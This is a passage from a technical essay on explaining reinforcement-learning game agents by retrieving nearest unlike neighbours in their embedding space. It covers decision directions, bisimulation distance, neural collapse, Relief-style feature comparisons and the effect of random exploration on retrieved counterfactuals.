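A small distance between two embeddings can mean several things, and most of what the distance measures may be unrelated to the agent's choice of action. How much is related depends partly on the shape of the action head and partly on training. The effect of the action head's shape can be calculated exactly, but the evidence on training is less complete.

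### The directions that decide the action

The decision margin between actions $a$ and $a'$ is $(w_a - w_{a'}) \cdot z$ plus a constant. The margin changes fastest when the embedding $z$ moves along the vector $w_a - w_{a'}$, by $\lVert w_a - w_{a'} \rVert$ per unit of distance, and stays the same when $z$ moves at right angles to that vector.

The minimum distance to an unlike neighbour follows from this. Suppose the query $z$ has margin $m$, and $z'$ is a state where the agent prefers $a'$, so that the margin there is zero or less. Subtracting one margin from the other cancels the constant:

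$$(w_a - w_{a'}) \cdot (z - z') \geq m$$

The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the distance $\lVert z - z' \rVert_2$ is at least $m / \lVert w_a - w_{a'} \rVert_2$, the minimum given earlier.

If the user accepts any other action, the minimum distance is the smallest of these values over all the alternatives, which may not be the value for the second most probable action. For example, an action with a margin of 1 and a weight difference of length 1 is at least 1 away, but a less probable action with a margin of 1.5 and a weight difference of length 3 could be as close as 0.5.

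The bound holds only if the agent preferred $a'$ in the stored state. If the recorded action was random exploration, the state could be closer than the bound.

An agent with six actions has six scores, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged, so only the differences between the rows of $W$ matter. The five differences $w_1 - w_6, \dots, w_5 - w_6$ generate all the others. For example, $w_1 - w_2$ is the first minus the second. The choice of action therefore depends on at most 5 of the embedding's 256 dimensions.

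These five dimensions are directions in the embedding space, not five of the 256 numbers. Each direction combines many of the numbers, and every number may influence the choice of action. But the embedding can change in at least 251 independent directions without altering the probability of any action.

The last layer of Olson and colleagues' agent also outputs the value, an estimate of future reward that the training algorithm uses. The value depends on one more direction in the embedding, which leaves at least 250 directions that affect no output.

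L2 distance weights all 256 dimensions of the embedding equally. If the difference between two embeddings pointed in a random direction, the five decision directions would account for 5/256 of the squared distance on average, or about 2%. Differences in a trained network are not random, so the share could be much higher or lower. Olson and colleagues measure closeness in the embedding because it directly influences the action probabilities, which is a reasonable argument but applies only to the five decision directions.

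### Splitting the distance

Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the decision directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \lVert P(z - z') \rVert^2 + \lVert (I - P)(z - z') \rVert^2$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the margin was $2x - 1$, so only $x$ affects the decision. The query was at (1.0, 0.0), and the search returned (0.45, 0.80). The squared distance between them is $0.55^2 + 0.80^2 = 0.9425$, of which $y$ contributes 0.64, or 68%.

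To see the effect of dropping the second part and searching by the decision directions alone, we add one more unlike state to the record, at (0.48, 3.00), where the margin is −0.04.

| Stored embedding | L2 distance | Distance in $x$ only | Distance in $y$ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.45, 0.80) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| (0.48, 3.00) | 3.04 | 0.52 | 3.00 |

Each way of measuring returns a different state. The projection onto $x$ returns the new state, which is by far the farthest of the three by L2 distance, so the remedy gives a worse result, at least for someone who wants to see a small change.

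The projection keeps only what determines the action probabilities, which is a problem because the search then ignores the rest of the scene. It looks for a state whose action probabilities are as similar as possible to the query's but whose most probable action is different. Two frames in which left and right are almost equally probable would count as close even if a bullet caused the near-tie in one and an alien caused it in the other.

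Searching by $y$ alone does the opposite and returns (0.00, 0.00). This is closer to the purpose of a counterfactual, because the part of the embedding that affects the choice changes while the rest stays the same. The 251 other directions are therefore useful to the search if they carry information about the scene. But this distance doesn't limit the change in $x$, so the search could return a state where the agent's preferences are drastically different.

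A compromise is to keep both parts and weight them:

$$d_\lambda^2 = \lVert P(z - z') \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert (I - P)(z - z') \rVert^2$$

In the example, the search returns (0.48, 3.00) when $\lambda$ is below about 0.004, (0.00, 0.00) when it is above about 1.09, and (0.45, 0.80) in between. Ordinary L2 distance has $\lambda = 1$, so a slightly heavier weight on $y$ would have given the cleaner comparison. But no value of $\lambda$ is right for every network, because networks scale their activations differently.

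### The same policy with different neighbours

That scaling is arbitrary. Doubling the weights that produce $y$ in the two-dimensional agent doesn't change its action probabilities in any state, because the action head gives $y$ no weight. But the stored state at (0.45, 0.80) moves to (0.45, 1.60), and an L2 search now returns (0.00, 0.00), as the search with standardised distance did.

More generally, for any invertible matrix $M$,

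$$Wz + b = (WM^{-1})(Mz) + b$$

Replacing the embedding $z$ with $Mz$ and the head $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, for an invertible matrix $M$, leaves the agent's policy unchanged but usually changes the nearest neighbours. An agent's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which of its states are close. Any meaning closeness has must come from how training shaped the network.

Olson and colleagues trained their agent with a policy-gradient method, meaning one that directly raises the probability of actions that turned out well. The effect on an embedding depends on the derivative

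$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial z} = w_a - \sum_j p_j w_j = \sum_j p_j (w_a - w_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the current probability of action $j$. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, split this kind of update into a pull towards the best action's row of weights and a push away from the other rows. Every term on the right is a difference between two rows. The policy's training signal therefore pushes an embedding only along the decision directions, and the value output adds a push along its own direction. States where the same action pays off tend to move together, and so do states with similar expected reward.

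The other directions get no direct push from training, but they still carry information. The network starts with random weights, so its embedding responds to many kinds of patterns on the screen before any training. Later updates change layers that all states share, which can move embeddings in any direction. The rows of $W$ also change during training, so a direction that once mattered may stop mattering but still carry the old information. The policy gradient has no term that removes information the agent doesn't need.

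### Maps of the embedding

Researchers have tried to find out which states are close in the embedding by plotting it in two dimensions, usually with t-SNE. This method converts the distances between the high-dimensional points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves points on a plane until their probabilities match the originals as closely as possible.

The early maps were of deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward for each action and take the one with the highest estimate. DeepMind, which developed these networks, published a map for Space Invaders in 2015. Frames that looked alike were mostly near each other, but some frames that looked different were also close and had similar expected rewards. Some of these differed in their barriers, which matter little near the end of a level.

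In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied three games in more detail, using 120,000 game states with 512 activations each. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for oxygen. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, but surfacing without one costs a life. The map separated states with a diver from states without one, and low oxygen from high oxygen. In Breakout, a bug sometimes lets the ball pass through the bricks before the player has finished making a tunnel. These states formed a separate cluster, and the network gave them the same high value as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the representation reflected the dynamics of the game as well as the pixels.

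Some clusters were less sensible. At the start of a game there are no earlier frames, so the input includes blank ones as padding. The initial states ended up in small zones of their own, at least partly because of this padding, and their value estimates were wrong.

A person also had to interpret the clusters. Zahavy and colleagues coloured the maps by features they had chosen and extracted by hand, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level. This can confirm that states with similar values of a chosen feature lie close together on the map, but it can easily miss a feature that nobody thought to extract.

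Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, raised two further objections. First, an Atari game has a fixed scene, so frames that mean the same thing for play usually look the same too, and either similarity could explain why they cluster. Second, t-SNE is unstable. The map changed drastically when they changed the random seed or removed half of the states. This instability doesn't affect retrieval, which uses the original distances, but it weakens conclusions about the embedding that are based on how a map looks.

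Zhang and colleagues instead used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels with varied scenery. They also replaced t-SNE with a small network that learns a fixed two-dimensional map while the agent trains, and added a module that divides the map into clusters. In Ninja, a game of jumping between ledges, the clusters grouped similar stretches of play from levels that looked different. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated statements about how interpretable the clusters were. The average ratings were above 4 out of 5, except on two statements for the game FruitBot.

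This is good evidence that an agent's embedding can group states by their role in the game, but weaker evidence that an ordinary agent's embedding does. The new module was part of the training, and Zhang and colleagues report that it made the clusters in the agent's own features denser. They found no clear clusters in a t-SNE map for an agent trained without the module on the game CoinRun. t-SNE may have failed to show clusters that exist, but someone who retrieves counterfactuals from a standard agent shouldn't assume that they do.

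### Bisimulation distance

The maps raise the question of which states ought to be close. One precise answer is bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they offer the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, define it for whole histories of observations and actions, since a single observation may not reveal everything that matters. Written for states, the definition says that $s \sim t$ is allowed only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$ of equivalent states,

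$$R(s, a) = R(t, a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid s, a) = P(G \mid t, a)$$

Here $R$ is the distribution of the immediate reward, and $P(G \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state belongs to $G$. Putting every state in its own group satisfies the definition trivially. The useful grouping has the largest groups, because it discards as much information as possible while keeping everything needed to act optimally.

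Exact equivalence is rare, so there is also a graded version, the bisimulation distance. In a game without chance, where action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s_a$ and from $t$ to $t_a$, it is

$$d(s, t) = \max_a \big[\, \lvert r(s,a) - r(t,a) \rvert + \gamma\, d(s_a, t_a) \,\big]$$

The first term compares the immediate rewards, and the second compares the successor states by the same measure. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later differences count for less. When the successor is random, the second term becomes a distance between two probability distributions over successors.

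Two frames can look almost identical and still be far apart in bisimulation distance. For example, a bullet's position may differ by only a couple of pixels, but in one frame the bullet is about to destroy the ship and in the other it will miss.

Closeness in the embedding also differs from similarity of action. A Space Invaders agent may move left in one state to dodge a bullet and in another to get a shot at an alien. The rewards and successor states differ even though the action is the same.

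Even states with equal values can be far apart. Suppose only one action is available and $\gamma$ is 0.9. State $s$ gives a reward of 10 now and then the game ends, while $t$ gives nothing now and 11.1 at the next step, and then the game ends. Both have a value of about 10. But their immediate rewards differ by 10 and their successors are 11.1 apart, so the distance between $s$ and $t$ is $10 + 0.9 \times 11.1 \approx 20$. States that are close do have similar values, because the optimal values of two states can't differ by more than their bisimulation distance.

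Bisimulation, however, depends on the game and its rewards and, in the form given here, not on the agent. It identifies states that a good agent could safely treat alike, whereas explaining a particular agent requires knowing which states that agent does treat alike. An agent may treat two states alike even though bisimulation separates them, or treat them differently even though bisimulation doesn't. Bisimulation therefore shouldn't be taken as the true distance that an agent's embedding approximates.

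For example, two frames that differ only in the displayed score have a bisimulation distance of zero if the score doesn't affect play. But the saliency maps of Zahavy and colleagues suggested that their networks used the score pixels to estimate value, so these networks could give the two frames different embeddings. The blind agent from the user study gives identical embeddings to two states that differ only in the ship's position, because its input leaves that position out, even though it strongly affects what happens next. Retrieval by bisimulation distance would hide the flaw in both agents.

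Some methods train the embedding to approximate bisimulation. Freed and colleagues train theirs to predict rewards and its own next value, and its nearest neighbours tend to share the same task state even when their backgrounds differ. Their proofs show that an embedding that keeps the entire history also makes these predictions perfectly, so training for prediction alone does not ensure that irrelevant details are removed. In their method, a separate limit on how much information the embedding can hold favours dropping those details. A standard Atari agent with a 256-activation embedding has no such explicit limit, and the embedding has far more dimensions than the agent's outputs require.

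### If embeddings collapse

Training could also push an embedding to the opposite extreme, where it keeps only the action. Something similar, called neural collapse, happens in image classifiers trained for long enough. The embeddings of all images in a class move towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible.

In the even arrangement of $K$ classes, the points all lie at the same distance $r$ from their common centre, and the angle between any two, seen from the centre, has cosine $-1/(K-1)$. This angle is 180 degrees for two classes and about 102 degrees for six. The classifier's rows of weights line up with the same points.

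If an agent's embedding collapsed in this way, with actions in place of classes, the distance between two states with the same action would be zero. The distance between any two states with different actions would be

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2K}{K-1}}$$

which is $1.55\,r$ for six actions. All of this distance would lie in the decision directions, compared with 2% for a random difference. This may sound ideal, but every unlike state in the record would then be equally far from the query. A search would have no basis for preferring a nearly identical frame to one from a different part of the game, which is one way that retrieval can fail. The decision boundary would lie exactly halfway between the points, so the nearest unlike neighbour would always be at twice the minimum distance that the margin allows.

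The evidence for collapse in agents is mixed. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou and colleagues call it action collapse. They found it clearly in a small grid world with four moves, designed so that each move was best in the same number of states and every state came up equally often. They also found it in a car-racing game, but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. They attribute its absence in realistic environments to incomplete exploration and to some states or actions being much more common than others. These conditions also hold in Space Invaders, so a full collapse seems unlikely there, though this is an inference from two other games. For Breakout and Pong, the first experiment tracked only the weights of the action head and did not directly measure how tightly the embeddings clustered.

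Collapse happens more easily when an agent learns by imitation. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024) describes a network trained to copy a controller that always applies either full throttle or full brake until it reaches its target. The network's embeddings clustered clearly by action. Copying such a controller is a classification problem with the correct action as the label, so the result is about what one would expect from image classifiers.

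In milder cases, the embeddings use only some of the available directions, but states with the same action remain distinct. The number of directions they effectively use is their effective rank. If recorded embeddings varied equally along 20 directions, including all five decision directions, those five would account for a quarter of the typical squared distance. One can estimate the effective rank from the record of play alone, because the covariance matrix of the stored embeddings shows how much they vary in each direction.

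Zhou and colleagues regard collapse as desirable. They propose fixing the action head in the evenly spread arrangement from the start and training only the rest of the network. They prove that the best possible embeddings then collapse, even if some actions are much more common than others. However, the proof treats each embedding as a free variable rather than as the output of a network. When they fixed the head, the average embeddings for the different actions in Breakout and Pong moved towards equal angles, and the agents scored higher in most of the games and algorithms tested. If the embeddings for each action also bunched together, as the proof predicts, a developer who used the method to improve an agent's scores would also make its nearest neighbours less informative about it.

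## How should the differences between the two states be read?

A retrieved counterfactual usually differs from the query state in several ways. The ship may have moved, an alien may be missing, and a barrier may have more holes. Any of these differences could be the reason the agent chose a different action, or could be there only because of which frames the record contained.

### Absent, encoded and used

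A feature of the game, such as the ship's horizontal position, is encoded in the embedding if the 256 activations contain any information about its value, and absent otherwise. The agent uses the ship's position in a particular choice if moving the ship, with everything else unchanged, would change the action.

An agent can encode a feature without that feature affecting its current choice. Moving the ship may shift the embedding only in directions that the action head ignores. Or it may lower the decision margin, say from 3 to 1, which leaves the choice the same, though an equal drop could change the choice in a state with a smaller margin.

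Networks encode a lot of information that they don't use. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) read the true values of features such as object positions from the memory of 22 Atari games. They trained linear classifiers to predict these values from a network's 256 outputs. Even when the network had random weights, the classifiers for Breakout reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.51, compared with 0.17 for always guessing the most common value. This network was untrained, so finding a feature in an embedding is weak evidence that the agent uses it.

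A single retrieved pair isn't enough to distinguish the three possibilities. Suppose the ship is 40 pixels further left in the retrieved state. If the embedding doesn't encode the ship's position, the search ignores it, and the ship could have ended up anywhere. If the position is encoded but doesn't affect the agent's action, the search favours frames with the ship nearby, but it can still return one where the ship has moved 40 pixels if everything else matches closely. If the agent uses the position, the move may be why it acted differently.

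A ship that is in the same position in both states is no easier to interpret. The search may have favoured states with that position because the network encodes it, or the match may be a coincidence.

### The same change with opposite readings

If a generator changes only what affects the agent's action, an object the agent ignores stays where it was. The generator of Olson and colleagues approximates this by redrawing the query frame from the action probabilities and a compressed description of the frame, from which training is meant to remove anything that predicts the action. Anything unrelated to the action should therefore remain in the description and reappear unchanged.

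An object that never changes while others often do is therefore one the agent ignores. In examples Huber and colleagues show from their own generator, the ship stays in place for the blind agent and changes for the normal one.

Retrieval has no such constraint, because an object that is absent from the embedding adds nothing to the distance.

| The ship's position is | With an ideal generator, the ship | With retrieval, the ship |
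|---|---|---|
| absent from the embedding | stays put | can be anywhere |
| encoded but without effect | stays put | tends to stay close |
| used in this choice | may move | may move |

If an ideal generator produced the pictures, a ship that moves in many of them means that the agent uses its position, while a ship that rarely moves suggests that the agent ignores it. If a search retrieved the pictures, frequent movement could equally mean that the network does not encode the ship, and rare movement suggests that it does.

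Olson and colleagues found that the blind agent's retrieved counterfactuals often showed the ship in a different position, while the generated ones never did. Their tutorial told both groups of participants that the highlights show "where the AI is looking for change to occur", which is wrong for retrieval, though roughly true of a good generator.

If the ship's position were spread evenly over 100 pixels and the search ignored it, the ship would be more than 5 pixels from its position in the query in about nine out of ten retrieved states. Participants would then nearly always see a highlighted ship that they could misread. The normal agent's embedding presumably encodes the ship, so its retrieved frames might show smaller moves, and the normal agent could look like the blind one.

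This argument is based on how the two methods work and is not a reported finding. One result from the user study counts against its stronger version, that retrieval made the blind agent look like the more attentive one. Participants' answers about which objects each agent attended to pointed towards the correct flaw in both groups, although much more weakly with retrieval. If the stronger version were true, the retrieval group's answers should have pointed the other way.

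One possible explanation is that the blind agent's embedding still contains some information about the ship's position. The mask hides the ship, but a bullet that has just left the ship is directly above it, and damage on the underside of a barrier shows where the ship has been firing from. If the network encodes these clues, the search will hold the ship's position somewhat steady. The agent still wouldn't be using the ship itself, because moving only the ship wouldn't change the network's input.

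Features that never vary pose a different problem. Olson and colleagues also tried hiding the barriers from an agent, but this had no effect because the agent eventually learned where they were. The barriers are in the same place in every game, so the network can store their location in its weights. No recorded frame has them anywhere else, so no retrieved counterfactual could reveal that the agent depends on their location.

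A comment from one participant in the retrieval group shows them applying the generator's rule. They suspected that the malfunctioning agent couldn't see the barriers, because the barriers had more damage on the ship's side than on the aliens' side. The participant changed their mind after seeing the summary chart, because they had marked the barriers as visible to the agents almost every time. The conclusion was correct, as both agents could see the barriers. But the barriers could just as well keep changing in retrieved pictures because the network doesn't encode them.

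### Reading many neighbours at once

With many neighbours, it becomes possible to measure how steady the search holds each feature. For this purpose the neighbours can have any action. The measure compares how much the feature varies among them with how much it varies in general:

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of the feature among near neighbours}}{\text{variance of the feature in all recorded frames}}$$

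The numerator is the variance of the feature among a few neighbours of a query, averaged over many queries. The ratio is near 0 when states close together in the embedding nearly always have similar values of the feature, and near 1 when closeness gives almost no information about it.

In an invented example, the ship's position has a standard deviation of 20 pixels over the whole record and 19 among near neighbours. The variance ratio is $19^2/20^2 = 0.90$, so the ship's position is hardly encoded. The position of the block of aliens has a standard deviation of 30 pixels over the whole record and 6 among near neighbours. The ratio is $6^2/30^2 = 0.04$, so the aliens' position is encoded. If both the ship and the aliens have moved by 25 pixels in a retrieved counterfactual, only the aliens' movement needs an explanation.

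The number of queries matters. For a roughly normal feature, with $k$ neighbours for each of $n$ independent queries, the relative error of the numerator is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(k-1)}}$$

With five neighbours of a single query, this is 71%, which is good enough to tell 0.04 from 1 but not nearly good enough to tell 0.90 from 1. With 200 queries it is 5%, and the difference between 0.90 and 1 is barely detectable.

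Someone also has to supply the feature's value in every frame, as with the maps of the embedding. For Atari games, many of these values are available as labels that Anand and colleagues extracted from the game's memory. Space Invaders has seven such labels, including one for the position of the player's ship.

A low ratio doesn't show that the network encodes the feature directly. In Space Invaders, the aliens move down the screen and become fewer as a round goes on. If a network encoded only their height, the two states would still tend to have fairly similar numbers of aliens.

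A more serious problem is that a high ratio can make a feature look absent when the agent relies on it heavily. Suppose that moving the ship shifts the embedding by only 0.1, in a direction where the action head has a weight of 50. The shift would have little influence on which states are nearest, so the ratio would be close to 1, but it would change the decision margin by 5, which is enough to reverse most choices. A linear classifier could still find such a feature, so it is worth training one before calling any feature absent.

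### What neighbours share under VIBES and DreamerV3

Freed and colleagues ran this kind of neighbour analysis on VIBES, their bisimulation-based method, and on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment partly by reconstructing the images it receives. In their tasks, a simulated robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a faucet in front of a realistic indoor scene. The scene, which was irrelevant to the task, was picked from a pool of 88 at the start of each episode and stayed the same until the end.

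For each of six training runs, they encoded 50 episodes, or 5,000 frames, and retrieved the five nearest neighbours of every frame by standardised L2 distance. They excluded frames from the query's own episode because these always share its background and would have made any encoder appear overly sensitive to it.

The background is a category rather than a number, so Freed and colleagues counted how many neighbours had the same background scene as the query. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

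| Task | VIBES | DreamerV3 | No dependence on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 40.9% ± 7.1 | 1.1% |
| Turn Faucet | 5.6% ± 2.4 | 41.0% ± 7.1 | 1.1% |

In the Lift Cube pictures, neighbours under VIBES mostly came from different rooms but had the gripper and cube in a similar arrangement. Neighbours under DreamerV3 often came from the same room even when the arrangement was different.

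DreamerV3's 41% is very close to the highest average anyone could expect, which is about 43%. If each of 50 episodes has a scene chosen at random from 88, the chance that none of the other 49 has the query's scene is $(87/88)^{49} \approx 0.57$, so more than half of the queries probably had no frame with the same background to find. VIBES was far below 43% but still clearly above 1.1%, so its representation kept some information about the room.

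Freed and colleagues also looked at 20 queries from a simpler task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target in front of a distracting video. The neighbours had different backgrounds and arm colours, but the arm was in the same pose relative to the target. Sometimes the arm and target were both rotated about the centre. The best movements are the same after such a rotation, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the absolute angle. This part of the analysis was done by looking at pictures, as was a similar one in *CLAW* (2026). There, the neighbours of a robot's movement showed similar gripper motion with quite different objects.

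These neighbours were allowed to have the same action as the query, so they show what the networks encode, not what decides the action. They also come from the state of a learned model of the environment, not the layer just before the action outputs. In VIBES, another four-layer network turns that state into an action and could discard the background.

DreamerV3 may therefore encode the room thoroughly but not use that information when choosing actions. Its rewards did not differ significantly from those of VIBES, which fits this explanation. But training and evaluation used the same 88 rooms, so an agent that relied on the background would not necessarily have received lower rewards.

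### Comparing like with unlike neighbours

One can get closer to what decides an action by comparing neighbours that share the query's action with neighbours that don't. A feature that is encoded but has no effect should differ from the query by about the same amount in both groups, while a feature the agent uses should differ more in the neighbours with a different action.

This idea has a long history in statistics on ordinary tables of data, where an algorithm called Relief uses it to find out which columns help to predict a category. Urbanowicz, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Relief-Based Feature Selection*, describe how it works. The algorithm picks $m$ cases at random. For each case $x_i$ it finds the nearest case of the same category, $H_i$ (the "hit"), and the nearest case of the other category, $M_i$ (the "miss"). *Feature Selection Tutorial with Python Examples* (2021) uses the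 term "nearest unlike neighbour" for the miss. The score of a feature $f$ is

$$W_f = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\mathrm{diff}_f(x_i, M_i) - \mathrm{diff}_f(x_i, H_i)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{diff}_f$ is the difference in the feature as a fraction of its full range, or simply 0 or 1 for a feature that is a category. Scores run from −1 to 1. For a categorical feature, the score approximates the probability that the feature differs in the nearest miss minus the probability that it differs in the nearest hit, an interpretation given in *Toward better feature weighting algorithms* (2015).

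Restricting the comparison to near neighbours helps when features matter only in combination. For example, whether an agent should dodge left or right depends on where a bullet is relative to the ship. Over a whole game, the average horizontal position of bullets may be the same whether the agent dodges left or right. But among states where the ship is in almost the same place, the bullet's position differs clearly between the two actions.

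To use the method on an agent, one replaces the category with the agent's action and finds neighbours by their distance in the embedding instead of between the features. It also makes sense to retrieve several neighbours for each action, as a later version called ReliefF does for each category. The ReliefF implementation in *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, uses five neighbours per category and weights the misses by how common their category is, so that a rare category (here, a rare action) doesn't count as much as a common one.

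An unlike neighbour is usually further from the query than a like neighbour, because it has to lie beyond the decision boundary. Everything the network encodes tends to differ more at a greater distance, whether or not it affects the action. A fairer comparison therefore uses like neighbours about as far from the query as the unlike ones. The following numbers, also invented, give the average difference from the query in pixels.

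| Feature | Nearest like neighbours | Like neighbours at matched distance | Unlike neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's position | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| Aliens' position | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Bullet's position | 6 | 9 | 20 |

At matched distance, the aliens differ no more when the action changes than when it stays the same. Comparing only with the nearest like neighbours would suggest that the aliens have some influence on the action, since they differ by 7 pixels in one group and 12 in the other. The ship differs a great deal in every column, as expected of a feature that is absent. Only the bullet differs much more when the action changes, which makes it the best candidate for something the agent uses.

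The comparison should measure differences from the query, as in the table, not the spread within each group. If the bullet were about 20 pixels further left than in the query in all the unlike neighbours, for example, the spread of its position among them would be small even though it differed from the query every time.

An average over many queries can also hide something that matters only occasionally, such as a barrier the agent attends to only while a bullet is overhead. It is better to compare neighbours within groups of similar queries, such as those with a bullet close to the ship.

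Even a large gap between like and unlike neighbours shows only a correlation. Urbanowicz and colleagues note that Relief gives high scores to all features related to the outcome, including those that duplicate each other, and that noisy features can distort the choice of neighbours. If the aliens' bullets tend to come from directly above the ship, the ship and the bullet will move together in the retrieved frames, and both may score highly even if the agent responds to only one of them. Finding out which one requires an experiment that moves one and leaves the other in place.

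## When do retrieved counterfactuals fail to tell the actions apart?

A search can return a real frame with a different recorded action without helping to explain why the two actions differ. Six conditions can cause this. Experiments support some of them, and the others follow from how agents choose actions and how their records are produced.

### The record has no close state

The nearest unlike neighbour may be far from the case being explained. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* illustrates the problem with a program that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A man who weighs 80 kg and has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. One stored case is identical except that the man drank for an hour and a half and is under the limit, so the comparison clearly shows that time made the difference.

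Another stored case describes a woman who was under the limit after drinking 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach. She differs from the first man in four features, and one of them, the extra half unit, makes her more likely to be over the limit. If hers were the only stored case under the limit, the search would return it, and nobody could tell from it whether the time or the meal made the difference.

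Some of the game frames that Olson and colleagues retrieved had the same fault. Some showed an extra alien on the far side of the screen from the ship. In others, many aliens had appeared or disappeared, or the game had restarted.

How much a longer recording would help depends on the effective dimension $d$, the number of independent directions in which the recorded embeddings vary near the query. Let $N$ be the number of recorded states with an acceptable action. The expected number of them within a small distance $r$ of the query is about

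$$C N r^d$$

where $C$ depends on how densely the record covers that region. The nearest one lies roughly where this number reaches 1, so

$$r \approx (CN)^{-1/d} \propto N^{-1/d}$$

Halving the distance therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data.

| Effective dimension | Data needed to halve the distance | Reduction in distance from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 68% |
| 5 | 32 times | 37% |
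| 10 | 1,024 times | 21% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11% |

With ten effective dimensions, halving the nearest-neighbour distances in a record of 25 million steps would require expanding it to 25.6 billion steps, and the embeddings alone would fill about 26 TB.

This estimate is slightly optimistic because it treats the recorded states as independent, although successive frames are nearly identical. It also fits best when the agent is almost indifferent at the query. For a confident agent, the distance can't fall below the minimum that the margin imposes, however long the record is. More data then mainly reduces the differences that don't help change the action, and these shrink as $N^{-1/(d+1)}$, which is slower still.

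Yeh and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their records for pole balancing and StarCraft II were about equally long. In pole balancing, where an observation has only four numbers, the retrieved states were on average 1.3 times as far from the query as the states from a gradient-based generator. The ratio was 21 in StarCraft II, where an observation has several map layers. These distances are between observations, so an embedding with fewer effective dimensions might do better.

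Close pairs are also rare in ordinary tabular data. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth) compared cases with different outcomes in 20 datasets popular in case-based reasoning. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal barely raised that share.

These are shares of pairs, but a query needs only one good partner. The blood-alcohol dataset has about 9,300 cases and 19 million pairs with different outcomes. Of these pairs, 1.5% are good, which gives each case about 61 good partners on average, although some cases may have none. The iris dataset, a table of flower measurements, has 150 cases and 7,500 such pairs. Only 0.3% of them, about 22 pairs, are good, so at most about 45 of the 150 flowers can have a good partner.

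One can estimate the effective dimension $d$ from an existing record by searching a random tenth of the games and comparing the typical nearest-neighbour distance with that from the full record. If the distance is 26% longer with a tenth of the games, $d$ is about 10, since $10^{1/10} \approx 1.26$, and ten times as much play would bring little improvement. The test should leave out whole games, because if it left out single frames, near-copies of them would remain in the record.

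If more play won't help, one can reuse a close pair from elsewhere in the record. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) describes this method, which Keane and Smyth proposed for tabular data. A program first collects pairs of cases that have different outcomes but differ in at most two features. For a new query, it finds the pair whose first case is most similar to the query. It then copies only the second case's values for the differing features into the query. For a man of 75 kg who is over the limit, the program might use the pair of 80 kg men and change only his drinking time.

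Copying values produces a case that is not in the record, so it has to be run through the model to check that the outcome changes. Yeh and colleagues note that copying values is riskier for images than for tables, because it can easily produce an implausible picture. For a game frame, it may be better to tell the user that the record has no close counterfactual.

### The recorded action was random

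Suppose the agent has six actions and explores by acting at random on 20% of the recorded steps. A random pick matches the preferred action one time in six, so the share of recorded actions that differ from the agent's preference is

$$0.2 \times \frac{5}{6} = \frac{1}{6}$$

This is a serious problem for a search that looks for different actions. If a confident agent would choose the query's action in all of the thousand nearest recorded states, the search should reject them all. Instead it stops at the first random action, which on average belongs to the sixth-nearest state and has a 90% chance of being among the nearest 13. The user then sees two almost identical frames and looks for a reason for a difference that a random number generator produced.

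Specifying a target action makes this less frequent but doesn't prevent it. One in thirty recorded actions is a random pick of the target action, so the search stops on average at about the thirtieth-nearest state.

Olson and colleagues don't say whether they filtered out random actions, and they don't give the exploration rate for the retrieval record. If the rate was 20%, as it was for their generator's data, and the random actions stayed in the record, the retrieved state should usually have been one of the dozen or so recorded states nearest to the query, regardless of action. Yet many retrieved frames looked very different from their queries. Either random actions were rarer in the record, or even the nearest states looked different on the screen. The second explanation is plausible because objects that the embedding doesn't encode have no effect on the search.

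Random actions would also have made the user study's comparison less fair, because the generator learned from the action probabilities that the agent's network computed, and exploration doesn't alter those.

Huber and colleagues cleaned their data before training their own generator. They also let the agent explore on 20% of steps, but dropped every state in which the action was random. They then removed duplicate states, which are common because a trained agent tends to repeat a few good routes. Finally, they discarded examples of the more frequent actions until all actions were equally common.

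To see whether this mattered, they trained a second generator, without the cleaning, for one of their Pacman agents. Its validity was 0.45, compared with 0.59 for the first generator, and it left only half of the pixel values in each image unchanged, compared with 73%. This is good evidence that the cleaning as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping random actions. The experiment also tested a generator, not retrieval, so the effect on retrieval is an inference from the calculation above.

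Of these steps, removing duplicates helps retrieval, because they can fill a list of several neighbours with copies of the same scene. But discarding examples of common actions is harmful, because the closest match might be among the discarded states.

Relabelling random actions is better than deleting them. The record already contains every embedding, so a program can run the action head on each one and replace the recorded action with the one the agent prefers. For 25 million embeddings and six actions, this takes about 38 billion multiplications, roughly six times as many as a single exact search. Relabelling keeps every state in the record and ensures that the agent prefers another action in every retrieved counterfactual. Checking a single pair only requires running the action head on the retrieved state.

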